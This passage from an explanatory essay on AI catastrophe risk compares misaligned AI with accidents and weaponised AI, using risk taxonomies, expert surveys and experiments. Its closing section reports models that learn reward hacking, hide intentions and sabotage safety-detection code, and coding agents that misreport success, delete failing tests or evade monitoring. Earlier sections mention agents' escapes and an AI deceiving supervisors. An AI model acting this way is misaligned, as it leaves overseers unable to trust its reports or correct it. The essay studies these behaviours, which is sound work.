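These labels can overlap, because "accidental" describes what people intended and "internal" describes where the cause is. If a company trains a system on a flawed objective because managers ignored a warning, the resulting catastrophe is both. The labels resemble an older scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, he divided causes into internal and external, and then divided the external ones into intentional, accidental and environmental. In both schemes, a cause can be internal without anybody having wanted the result.

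A stronger reason to separate misalignment from accidents is that they need different remedies. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, group risks on this principle. ("AGI" is short for artificial general intelligence.) The first author is Rohin Shah, who defended the word "accident" against Krueger, and another is Allan Dafoe, who helped to introduce the idea of structural risk. They describe four areas:

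| Area | What happens | What drives the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

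An AI that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues would call that a mistake. They would call it misalignment if the AI gave its supervisors a convincing answer that it knew was wrong. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on an AI's mistakes as on human ones, because there is no adversary. Developers can test the system, release it in stages, check its actions and keep it away from situations with extreme stakes. Shah and colleagues recommend addressing misalignment by training the system better, but also by treating it as an untrusted insider, with limited access and close monitoring.

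Shah and colleagues also suggest reducing mistakes by making AI systems more capable. A more capable system would be less likely to burn out the transmission line. But if a system is working against its developers, greater capability could make it more dangerous. Putting both problems under "accidents" could therefore lead people to address one in a way that makes the other worse.

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper, it called the third area "accidents" instead of "mistakes", which explicitly excludes misalignment from accidents. This can still be reconciled with Shah's earlier defence of the word "accident", because the third area covers mistakes made by the AI. Misalignment is the developer's mistake, and a misaligned system may do exactly what it is trying to do.

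Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" broadly. They include harm that comes from an "instinctive" bias, and harm from a system that training has taught to honestly believe a harmful action is good. Their more exact definition covers harm that arises for "intrinsic reasons" (factors the AI system could in principle predict) that the designers would not endorse. This definition is useful because nobody has to prove what a machine knows. But a system with an instinctive bias is hardly an adversary, so part of the misalignment area resembles an ordinary design fault more than the table suggests.

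Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap, leave some risks out and are not a categorisation. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would combine misalignment with misuse. A government that builds an AI weapon and uses it as planned fits neither area, because both require harm the developer did not intend.

Other classifications also separate misaligned AI from accidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), a 2025 framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI has four types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) has no main category for accidents. It treats them, along with competition and corporate indifference, as things that make misuse, misalignment and systemic risks worse. The paper is less clear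 about whether misalignment requires good intentions. Its summary says that misalignment can occur "irrespective of developer intentions", but it later says that misalignment occurs despite good intentions. If a would-be dictator's AI escapes and kills everyone, that is misalignment only on the first description.

### Treating the machine as an agent

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that researchers studied dangerous technologies closely but neglected the agents who might use them. One world might have many weapons capable of destroying its inhabitants, who are peaceful and compassionate, while another has a single such weapon and warlike inhabitants. Anyone who looked only at the weapons would think the first world more dangerous. Torres thought most writers made this error with superintelligence, describing it as a risky technology even though it would make its own decisions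 and pursue its own goals.

Torres lists superintelligence first among five kinds of agent that might purposely cause an existential catastrophe. The list comes under "agential terror", which is an awkward fit because Torres thinks a superintelligence is more likely to destroy humanity for being in its way than out of malice. The comparison with terrorists is still useful. Torres points out that a person who wanted to cause human extinction would have to accept dying too, which rules out most states and political terrorists. A machine might survive without humans, so this restraint need not apply to it. But neither "terror" nor "error" describes a superintelligence well, because it would be acting on purpose but probably without malice.

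Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* starts from Torres's distinction and adds two other human causes of catastrophe. One is people who accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as owners of AI companies who put profit before safety. The other is interaction among many agents, as in an arms race. The paper then sorts AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose agency is involved, to determine whether prevention should be directed at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

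Turchin and Denkenberger give non-aligned AI its own column, in a group of cases where humans and AI are both agents. If such an AI became dangerous, they would still blame people, either safety researchers or the organisation that built it without doing enough safety research.

They also argue that most accidents have one main contributor, and that most prevention should focus on it. Their example is the Uber crash of 2018, where they think the car clearly needed to recognise pedestrians better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew nearly the opposite lesson, because engineers had switched off the emergency brake. So the main contributor can be hard to identify even after investigators have studied a crash, and it would be harder to identify with an AI whose behaviour came from training.

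### Whose intention counts

Slattery and colleagues' database shows how writers on AI risk usually describe the danger. The researchers recorded whether each source presented a risk as caused by humans or by AI, and as intentional or unintentional. They analysed 1,612 risks from 65 classifications. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the collection has since grown to over 1,700 risks from 74 classifications. The table gives the earlier results for three kinds of risk, and leaves out cases that were unclear or had some other cause.

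| Kind of risk | Caused by AI | Caused by humans | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 72% | 9% | 50% | 13% |
| AI that lacks capability or robustness | 66% | 19% | 5% | 70% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 15% | 76% | 85% | 1% |

Writers present misaligned AI as intentional about four times as often as unintentional, whereas they mostly present unreliable AI as unintentional. This doesn't settle whether misaligned AI is an accident, which in the catalogues of global catastrophe depends on what people intended. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and the goal can be a machine's. By that definition, a system that deceives people to avoid being shut down is acting intentionally, even if its developers never wanted it to.

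The definition also equates "expected" with "intended", as does one of the two definitions of an accident in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. For more than a third of the risks in the first row, the sources didn't make the intent clear. The figures are good evidence that writers see misaligned AI as different from unreliable AI, but not that they think anybody wants it.

The database also sorts risks by subject, grouping AI that pursues its own goals with other failures and limitations of AI systems, separately from malicious actors. This grouping is much closer to the accident label, so the database's two classifications support different sides.

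*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* avoids some of this confusion by asking separately about competence, meaning whether a system fails at something people want or succeeds at something they don't want. It classifies a sudden loss of control as caused by AI, "competent", and "variable" in intent. The AI only needs to be good enough at making and carrying out plans that end in catastrophe. The paper's historical parallel is the 1973 military coup in Chile, when the government lost control to an organised group with different aims. The coup is a better comparison than a chemical spill for what a powerful misaligned system might do, although the Chilean officers knew what they were planning and were not the product of an engineering mistake.

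### An agent made by mistake

Those who prefer the accident label can reply that the machine's agency, or at least its harmful goal, is itself unintended. Suppose that a prison clerk misreads a form and releases a murderer, who then kills someone. The release was a mistake and the killing was deliberate, and both descriptions hold because they apply to different events. Minsky's case fits the same pattern, since careless design accidentally produces a machine that then acts purposefully.

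Turchin and Denkenberger allow for something like this change. They say that faults in programming an AI's agency may count as human error, but that a full agent, with its own final goals and a model of itself, may count as autonomous. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' labels can also fit both descriptions, with "accident" for the origin and "agency" for the endgame. They allow, too, for an agent that deliberately tries to reach everyone but kills them by accident. An example would be a machine, accidental in origin, that deliberately set out to cure all human sadness and killed everyone because it misjudged the treatment.

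The reply convincingly explains where the first misaligned system would come from. A catalogue that sorts by origin can reasonably call that an accident, while a company deciding how to guard the system should prepare for an opponent. But the prison comparison is incomplete, because the murderer was dangerous before the clerk made the mistake, whereas a misaligned system would get its goal from the people who trained it. It might then help to build its successors, as AI already does. If it deliberately passed its goal on to a successor, the successor's goal would be one that the earlier system intended. People could still trace the catastrophe back to a human mistake, but that mistake would explain less of it with each new generation.

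## Misaligned and weaponised AI compared

Weaponised AI is AI that people deliberately use as a weapon, inside a weapon system or to build weapons. A catalogue that sorts risks by intent would list it under attacks and misaligned AI under accidents. This division works well when a terrorist uses an AI system to help with a biological weapon, but less well when a president's AI system falsely reports a nuclear attack.

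### Three meanings of weaponised AI

Weaponised AI most literally means an autonomous weapon, such as a drone that picks its own targets. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* defines these as weapons that could select and engage a target without a person overseeing the decision. An army that deploys one intends to kill, but the weapon may kill someone the army didn't mean to kill. One drone can't cause a global catastrophe, so the worry is mostly about how such weapons affect relations between states. *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, from Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, argues that military AI could make a war between great powers more likely, including a nuclear one. Decisions would be faster, and complicated systems would have more ways to go wrong. People also tend to trust a machine's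 output too readily, which is known as automation bias.

The term "weaponised AI" also covers systems that only give advice. Decision support systems analyse intelligence and recommend actions, but a human commander still gives the order. According to Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, several countries already use them on the battlefield. Garcia expects that commanders under time pressure may rely on the recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. Similar systems could also influence the decision to start a war. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of articles on that subject.

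*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, describes several ways AI could lead to nuclear war. In the simplest, a badly designed system in nuclear command and control sets off a weapon that no human meant to use. Willis and colleagues consider this the least likely. They think it much more likely that a leader orders retaliation because an AI system wrongly reports an incoming enemy strike. A leader might also start a nuclear war deliberately, overestimating the ability of sensors and AI to find and destroy all the enemy's nuclear forces first.

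These cases all involve weaponised AI, but they differ in what people intend. If the weapon goes off by itself, nobody has decided to use it. The misinformed leader decides to launch, but only because of the false alarm. Only the overconfident leader sets out to attack, but doesn't intend the war that follows if some enemy missiles survive.

AI can make nuclear war more likely even if it isn't connected to any nuclear weapon. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI makes one country much better at tracking another's missile submarines, the other may fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to use its weapons early in a crisis. Garcia lists this loss of confidence among the most serious long-term risks of military AI.

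The third meaning is AI that helps people make weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, includes large-scale cyberattacks and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons among the existing risks that AI makes worse. People usually mean this kind of harm when they speak of misuse, because it depends on a human who wants it. Small groups may gain the most, since powerful states can already hire experts.

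AI can contribute more to a cyberattack than to a biological weapon. A cyberattack consists largely of software and messages, so an AI system can carry out much of it without human help. Somebody has to physically make a biological weapon, by hand or with laboratory equipment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* accordingly has separate entries for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for geopolitical risk.

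### How the catalogues cover both

The Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012, has published catalogues of global risks for more than a decade, and its treatment of AI has changed a good deal in that time. *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) dealt mostly with a superintelligence that would escape control and seek resources. It called AI a unique risk because extinction was "more likely than lesser impacts". The reasoning was that an AI would turn on humans only if it expected to win, and that one able to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors.

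The 2015 entry discusses war as part of an alternative to superintelligence. If each improvement in intelligence brought smaller returns, no single system would dominate, and there would be many AI systems of varying ability. The main dangers would then be economic disruption, AI-enabled warfare and whatever other technologies the systems made possible. The report's executive summary, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, lists AI among the "emerging" risks, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The foundation did not sort its twelve risks by intent.

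In the *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018*, AI still had a separate entry from weapons of mass destruction. By 2022 the Global Challenges Foundation was giving deliberate and unintended harm roughly equal attention. It explained that experts feared people misusing an AI, or an AI being "far too competent" at a poorly defined task, rather than an AI suddenly becoming psychopathic. The 2022 chapter also discussed autonomous weapons separately.

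The *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* report has no AI entry because the foundation chose to focus on climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, published in December 2025, includes AI again, but the entry is called "AI in military decision-making". The foreword mentions the arms race in autonomous weapons. Garcia's AI chapter does not discuss superintelligence.

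The foundation's emphasis moved from superintelligence to military AI, with a gap in between. This is weak evidence that the danger itself has moved from one to the other. A single specialist in military AI wrote the 2026 chapter. The foundation is also mainly interested in international cooperation, and military AI is a natural subject for it because diplomats are already negotiating about it. The report also appeared seven months before the *Pacing the Frontier* statement.

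Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) used 254 responses from experts to identify which hazards on a list of 302 could escalate into a global catastrophe. They wrote their note, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. The ten hazards they chose include deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons and international armed conflict. AI could not be chosen because it was not on the original list. Respondents noticed the omission, and Stauffer and colleagues added AI and climate change as "drivers" that create or worsen other hazards.

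Under that heading, Stauffer and colleagues discuss engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, accidents and misaligned systems side by side. "Driver" describes weaponised AI well, since it makes wars and pandemics more likely or more deadly, but it doesn't suit a misaligned superintelligence, which would do the harm itself. They partly acknowledge this by also calling AI an existential risk "in and of itself".

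Willis and colleagues likewise treat AI mainly as an amplifier, and compare it to petrol on a fire. Unlike an asteroid or a bomb, AI has no physical effect of its own and has to work through something else. They say a malicious person could use AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI could influence critical systems in ways that conflict with human goals. They consider nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and infrastructure failure before turning to an AI takeover. They find "no compelling evidence" that a takeover could happen within 30 years and call such scenarios thought exercises.

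Willis and colleagues were not much more convinced by the other AI risks, so this is not a verdict for weaponised AI and against misaligned AI. They also found too little evidence that AI would turn existing dangers into global catastrophes within the same 30 years. They wrote in 2024, before the escapes and attacks by OpenAI's agents, which fell far short of a takeover but were not hypothetical.

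The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) gives the opposite emphasis. It describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe: more powerful warfare or military escalation, faster progress in dangerous sciences such as biotechnology, and loss of control over a superhuman system. It calls loss of control the most discussed route and the one most directly linked to extinction.

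These catalogues probably differ largely because they cover disasters of different sizes and dates. If the subject is extinction, misaligned superintelligence comes first. Disaster planners who look a few decades ahead and count catastrophes that most people would survive have more reason to think about war and disease.

### Evidence on biological misuse

An AI system that explains how to do something dangerous doesn't necessarily enable anyone to do it. Willis and colleagues stress that the path from knowledge to practice is long. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and laboratory work often fails for reasons that written instructions don't mention.

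Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they brought 153 novices into a real laboratory and randomly assigned them to use either the internet and leading AI models or the internet alone. Both groups attempted the same biology tasks, which the researchers chose because they resemble steps in potentially dangerous work.

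AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though these differences could be due to chance. The best estimate from the pooled results was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

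This is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and an effect of 2.62 would be worrying. Because the participants were novices, the trial also does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge.

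The models have also improved since then, and developers now have to make decisions about systems that nobody has tested in this way. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types of weapon and a higher one for help with novel types. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would give advance notice of a sudden jump in ability.

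A threshold decision is a judgement about when to take precautions, so it can be right even if no novice has succeeded with the model. Together, the trial and the thresholds suggest that the danger from AI-assisted biology is growing, but not that it is already catastrophic.

### The two dangers side by side

The table gives weaponised AI two columns because AI that takes part in a war has little in common with AI that helps someone make a weapon.

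| | Misaligned superintelligence | AI in weapons and military decisions | AI that helps people make weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends harm | No human, though the system may | Commanders intend some harm, but often not the war that results | The people who make or use the weapon |
| Capability needed | Far beyond the best humans at nearly all tasks | Present systems are enough | Enough to supply skills or knowledge the attackers lack |
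| Present evidence | Wrong goals and unauthorised actions in existing systems, but no attempt to take over the world | Armies already use such systems | No clear benefit to novices in 2025, and more capable models since |
| Likely warning | Perhaps little, if the system waits until it can win | Rising tension and false alarms, but possibly only minutes before a launch | Failed attempts, purchases and recruitment, if anybody notices |
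| Whether people stay in control | No | Officially yes, but less so as decisions speed up | Over the AI, yes, but perhaps not over a virus once it spreads |
| Worst outcome | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Nuclear war and worldwide famine | A pandemic worse than any in history, with extinction possible but disputed |

Weaponised and misaligned AI could become dangerous at different times because they require different levels of AI capability. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI power. An unreliable decision support system could contribute to a nuclear war this year, while misaligned superintelligence poses no direct danger until someone builds it. One can therefore consistently hold that weaponised AI is the greater danger now and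 that misaligned AI will be the greater danger later, though how much later depends on how quickly AI improves.

The entry on warning follows the foundation's 2015 argument that an AI would attack only if it expected to win. On that view, a dangerous system would look well behaved until it was too late. This assumes the system is patient and judges its chances accurately. A less capable one might act too early and fail, and the foundation thought people might be able to contain an AI that had to attack before it was ready. OpenAI's agents gave some warning of this kind in 2026. Such incidents will help only if the systems that make early mistakes resemble later systems that might not make them.

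A group planning an attack may also give itself away. For example, the Aum Shinrikyo sect's failed attempts to make an anthrax weapon gave the authorities a chance to stop it. They did not, and the sect went on to carry out attacks with nerve agents. Warnings from a crisis between nuclear powers are much easier to notice because governments watch each other constantly, but leaders may have to decide within minutes whether a warning is real.

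Control of the AI affects what people can do after a catastrophe begins. Two governments at war can agree to a ceasefire, even if AI systems have been advising both, and doctors can study a virus, but a misaligned superintelligence might plan around any response. Willis and colleagues' advice on recovery reflects part of this difference. They suggest storing food and medical supplies for nuclear war and developing medical treatments faster for pandemics. For AI they give no measures because, they say, nobody knows enough about how the catastrophe would unfold. A catastrophe caused by weaponised AI would mostly take a familiar form, so people could use plans they had made for wars and epidemics.

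The worst outcomes also differ, though less clearly than the table suggests. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one estimate that over five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, as smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and harvests failed. Other scientists expect less smoke and a milder outcome. Even under the worse estimate, some three billion people would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity badly placed to deal with other threats.

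They are more doubtful about engineered diseases. A natural pandemic would be very unlikely to kill everyone, because the disease would have to reach nearly all humans and be extraordinarily lethal. But people could design a pathogen worse than anything in nature, or release several at once. Some researchers consider the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens extremely low but don't rule it out, while others put it at several per cent over a century.

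### How each danger can lead to the other

Armies have a reason to use AI systems they don't fully trust, because a commander who waits for human analysis may lose to a rival who can decide in seconds. Garcia warns that this competition could lead states to deploy AI before they have tested it enough. A system trained on one kind of conflict may then be used in another, where its recommendations may make no sense. Suppose it mistakes a routine exercise for preparations to attack and recommends an alert. The other side's system detects the alert and recommends one too. Each side now has stronger evidence of hostile intent than before, and both governments may feel that events are confirming the advice.

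The Global Challenges Foundation warned in 2022 that a race to build autonomous weapons could become a race for advanced AI in general, in which developers cut corners and produce systems that behave unpredictably. In 2015, however, it had said that military systems might have more safeguards than others.

Generals do have no use for a weapon that disobeys them, and armed forces have long experience of keeping dangerous equipment under control. But Garcia notes that states guard information about their military AI so closely that other countries can't judge their intentions and tend to assume the worst. This secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for faults in the systems. A military developer may therefore care a great deal about obedience and still be less likely than a civilian company to find out that its AI isn't obedient.

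Military use also gives a misaligned system control of weapons it would otherwise have to acquire. Willis and colleagues asked what a highly capable AI that had escaped human control would need to do to cause a global catastrophe, and thought nobody had a clear answer. If the system already controlled weapons, an obvious answer is that it could use them. Stauffer and colleagues are particularly concerned about advanced AI with control over military systems, critical infrastructure and large resources. The people who gave an AI control of military systems would have intended it as a weapon against others, not themselves.

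Misalignment can also lead to the use of weapons. A misaligned system that expected people to interfere with its plans might use a cyberattack or a biological weapon to stop them. This would be an accident on the part of the system's makers, even though other people would be attacked with a weapon. Many of the abilities that would make a model useful to a terrorist would also make it dangerous by itself, so a laboratory that measures how much a model could help with a biological weapon learns something about both risks.

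In a crisis, people might not be able to tell a misaligned AI from a weaponised one. If an AI system in one country attacked another country's power grid without any instructions, the victims would have good reason to suspect the first country's government. That government might sincerely deny responsibility and not be believed. A misaligned system could start a war between humans this way even if it were far too weak to take over the world.

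People can also deliberately cause what looks like an accident. Willis and colleagues mention that an attacker could tamper with a decision support system so that it reports a nuclear strike that isn't happening. To the country that owns the system, this would look like a malfunction. A government might also attack first because it feared that a rival's superintelligence would leave it defenceless, even if that superintelligence didn't yet exist and would have been aligned.

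### What the probability estimates separate

Researchers have been collecting estimates of these risks since at least 2008. In July of that year, participants in the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the results. The survey was informal, and people who attend such a conference probably worry about catastrophe more than most. The table shows some of the median answers.

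| Cause | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

These figures are now of historical interest. Participants' median estimates gave superintelligent AI a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people and a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. For an engineered pandemic, the figures were 30 per cent and 2 per cent. Comparing medians in this way is rough, but participants evidently expected superintelligent AI to do either little harm or an enormous amount. The survey also separated nanotechnology weapons from nanotechnology accidents, and participants thought the weapons ten times as likely to cause extinction. It had only one row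 for AI, so nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent was for a machine with the wrong goals and how much was for one that people had used against their enemies.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. The AI figure is unusually clear because it is explicitly about misalignment. The pandemic figure covers both laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, whether or not AI is involved. The two figures therefore can't be used to compare the risks from misaligned and weaponised AI. Both are Ord's own judgement, and he meant them only as rough indications.

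In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used debate to try to improve on individual judgement. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, and rewarded good forecasts and persuasive reasons. The median expert on AI put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. For engineered pathogens, the median estimates were 1 per cent among experts on biological risks and 0.01 per cent among superforecasters.

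Both groups thought AI more likely than engineered disease to cause extinction, but their estimates of the risks were far apart, and months of discussion did little to bring them closer. The experts may have been more worried because they knew more about the technology, or because people who fear a technology are more inclined to study it. A record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't show who is right about an event that has never happened. Again, the AI figure did not separate accidents from attacks.

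In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran a survey that split the risk from AI by cause. They asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible. In three scenarios, AI systems had pursued the wrong goals or people had optimised a flawed measure. The others included a war that AI had made worse and intentional misuse. The 75 people who answered disagreed widely, and no scenario was a clear favourite.

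This kind of question is useful because its answers can be combined with an overall estimate. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and a 20 per cent chance that misuse would be to blame if it did. The risk from misuse is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. War is harder to assign, and Clarke and colleagues sensibly kept it separate from misuse, since a war can begin with a false alarm. However, the survey had few respondents, who came from a field that already took the risk seriously and answered before most people had used a chatbot.

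Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in autumn 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome. The median estimate was 5 per cent when the question was about AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 10 per cent when it was about this happening because humans could not control AI.

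Nobody could consistently believe that extinction through loss of control is more likely than extinction from AI in general, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But different people answered the two questions, so the respondents may not have contradicted themselves. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Still, the second question is one of the few in a large survey that isolates loss of control. On deliberate harm, Grace and colleagues asked about concern rather than probability. About 73 per cent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern.

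Earlier surveys of AI researchers gave similar median probabilities for an extremely bad long-run outcome. Willis and colleagues cite 5 per cent among 352 researchers in 2016, 2 per cent among 296 in 2019 and 5 per cent among 559 in 2022. The steadiness of these numbers is a little suspicious, because AI changed enormously over those years and 5 per cent is the sort of answer people give when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it.

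MIT's June 2026 study of 272 experts, a more recent attempt, had one category for "AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks" and another for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to MIT Sloan. This separates weapons from other risks better than a single question about AI does. But MIT Sloan describes the dangerous capabilities category as covering mass harm through either misuse or misalignment, so even an accurate probability for it would not show whether the harm was more likely to be deliberate or unintended.

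## What present AI systems show

Estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe are guesses about machines that nobody has built, but existing systems can show how an AI comes to do things its makers didn't want. Researchers have produced such behaviour in experiments, and developers have had to report it in their own products and laboratories. In each case one can ask whether any person intended or foresaw the harm, and whether the system itself aimed at it.

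### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained several language models on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with code that had security flaws, without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. On a selection of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time after this training and never before it.

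*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model. The effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code or insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples inserted the flaws without telling anyone.

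One criticism is that this training damages a model without giving it any new aim. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* holds that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. An experiment by Betley and colleagues partly answers this criticism. They also tested models trained to comply with harmful requests, and these did what a malicious user asked, whereas the models trained on insecure code usually still refused but volunteered hostile opinions more often. Training on insecure code therefore seems to do more than weaken safety training, though it need not give a model a lasting goal. The damage is also easy to repair once noticed. An OpenAI team reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples were enough.

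Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, so nobody had foreseen the harm. Since they published their findings, a developer who trains a model on carelessly chosen data can no longer claim that nobody knew what might happen.

### From cheating to sabotage

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but many train models on automatically marked programming tasks. A model can sometimes get full marks without doing the task, for example by writing code that prints the answers the tests expect. Researchers call this reward hacking.

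In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (reinforcement learning), a study of what such cheating can lead to. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where they knew the cheats would work. As they expected, it learned to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code about 12 per cent of the time.

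The headline in IBTimes UK says the model hid dangerous intent 70 per cent of the time. That figure comes from tests designed to bring out such behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. It is also risky to treat a model's written reasoning as proof of its intent, because research has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual goals (Fortune, 2026). The sabotage is better evidence because it is something the model did.

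The researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks that rewarded them because they wanted to find out what cheating leads to. This leaves them open to the objection that they set the model up, but other evidence suggests that models also misbehave without such help. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring each occurred in around 2 per cent of sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. The sessions show that agents misreport their work in ordinary use, but they don't establish that such habits grow into sabotage.

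Anthropic's researchers found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This resembles the result with educational insecure code, where the same act did less damage when it was permitted. Ordinary safety training was less successful because it made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

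### Cheating that spreads between agents

Both of those experiments changed a model through training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed only the information available to the models. The 17 experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, where an agent is one working session of a model.

Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore report the fault or submit correct code that failed. In many experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The table gives some results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most. They come from several experiments,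 so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

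The statement about acceptance had a large effect by itself. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without the statement. Some of this cheating may resemble the behavior of an employee who hears one rule from the handbook and another from the boss more than it resembles rebellion. But the rule against cheating was explicit, and the agents had an honest alternative.

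Vaid discusses the main rival explanation, which is that agents learn a method from a teammate's cheat. No honest solution could pass, so an agent that saw working code might simply copy it. Vaid tested this by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when one added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Approval therefore matters, but so does the method, since copying remained common.

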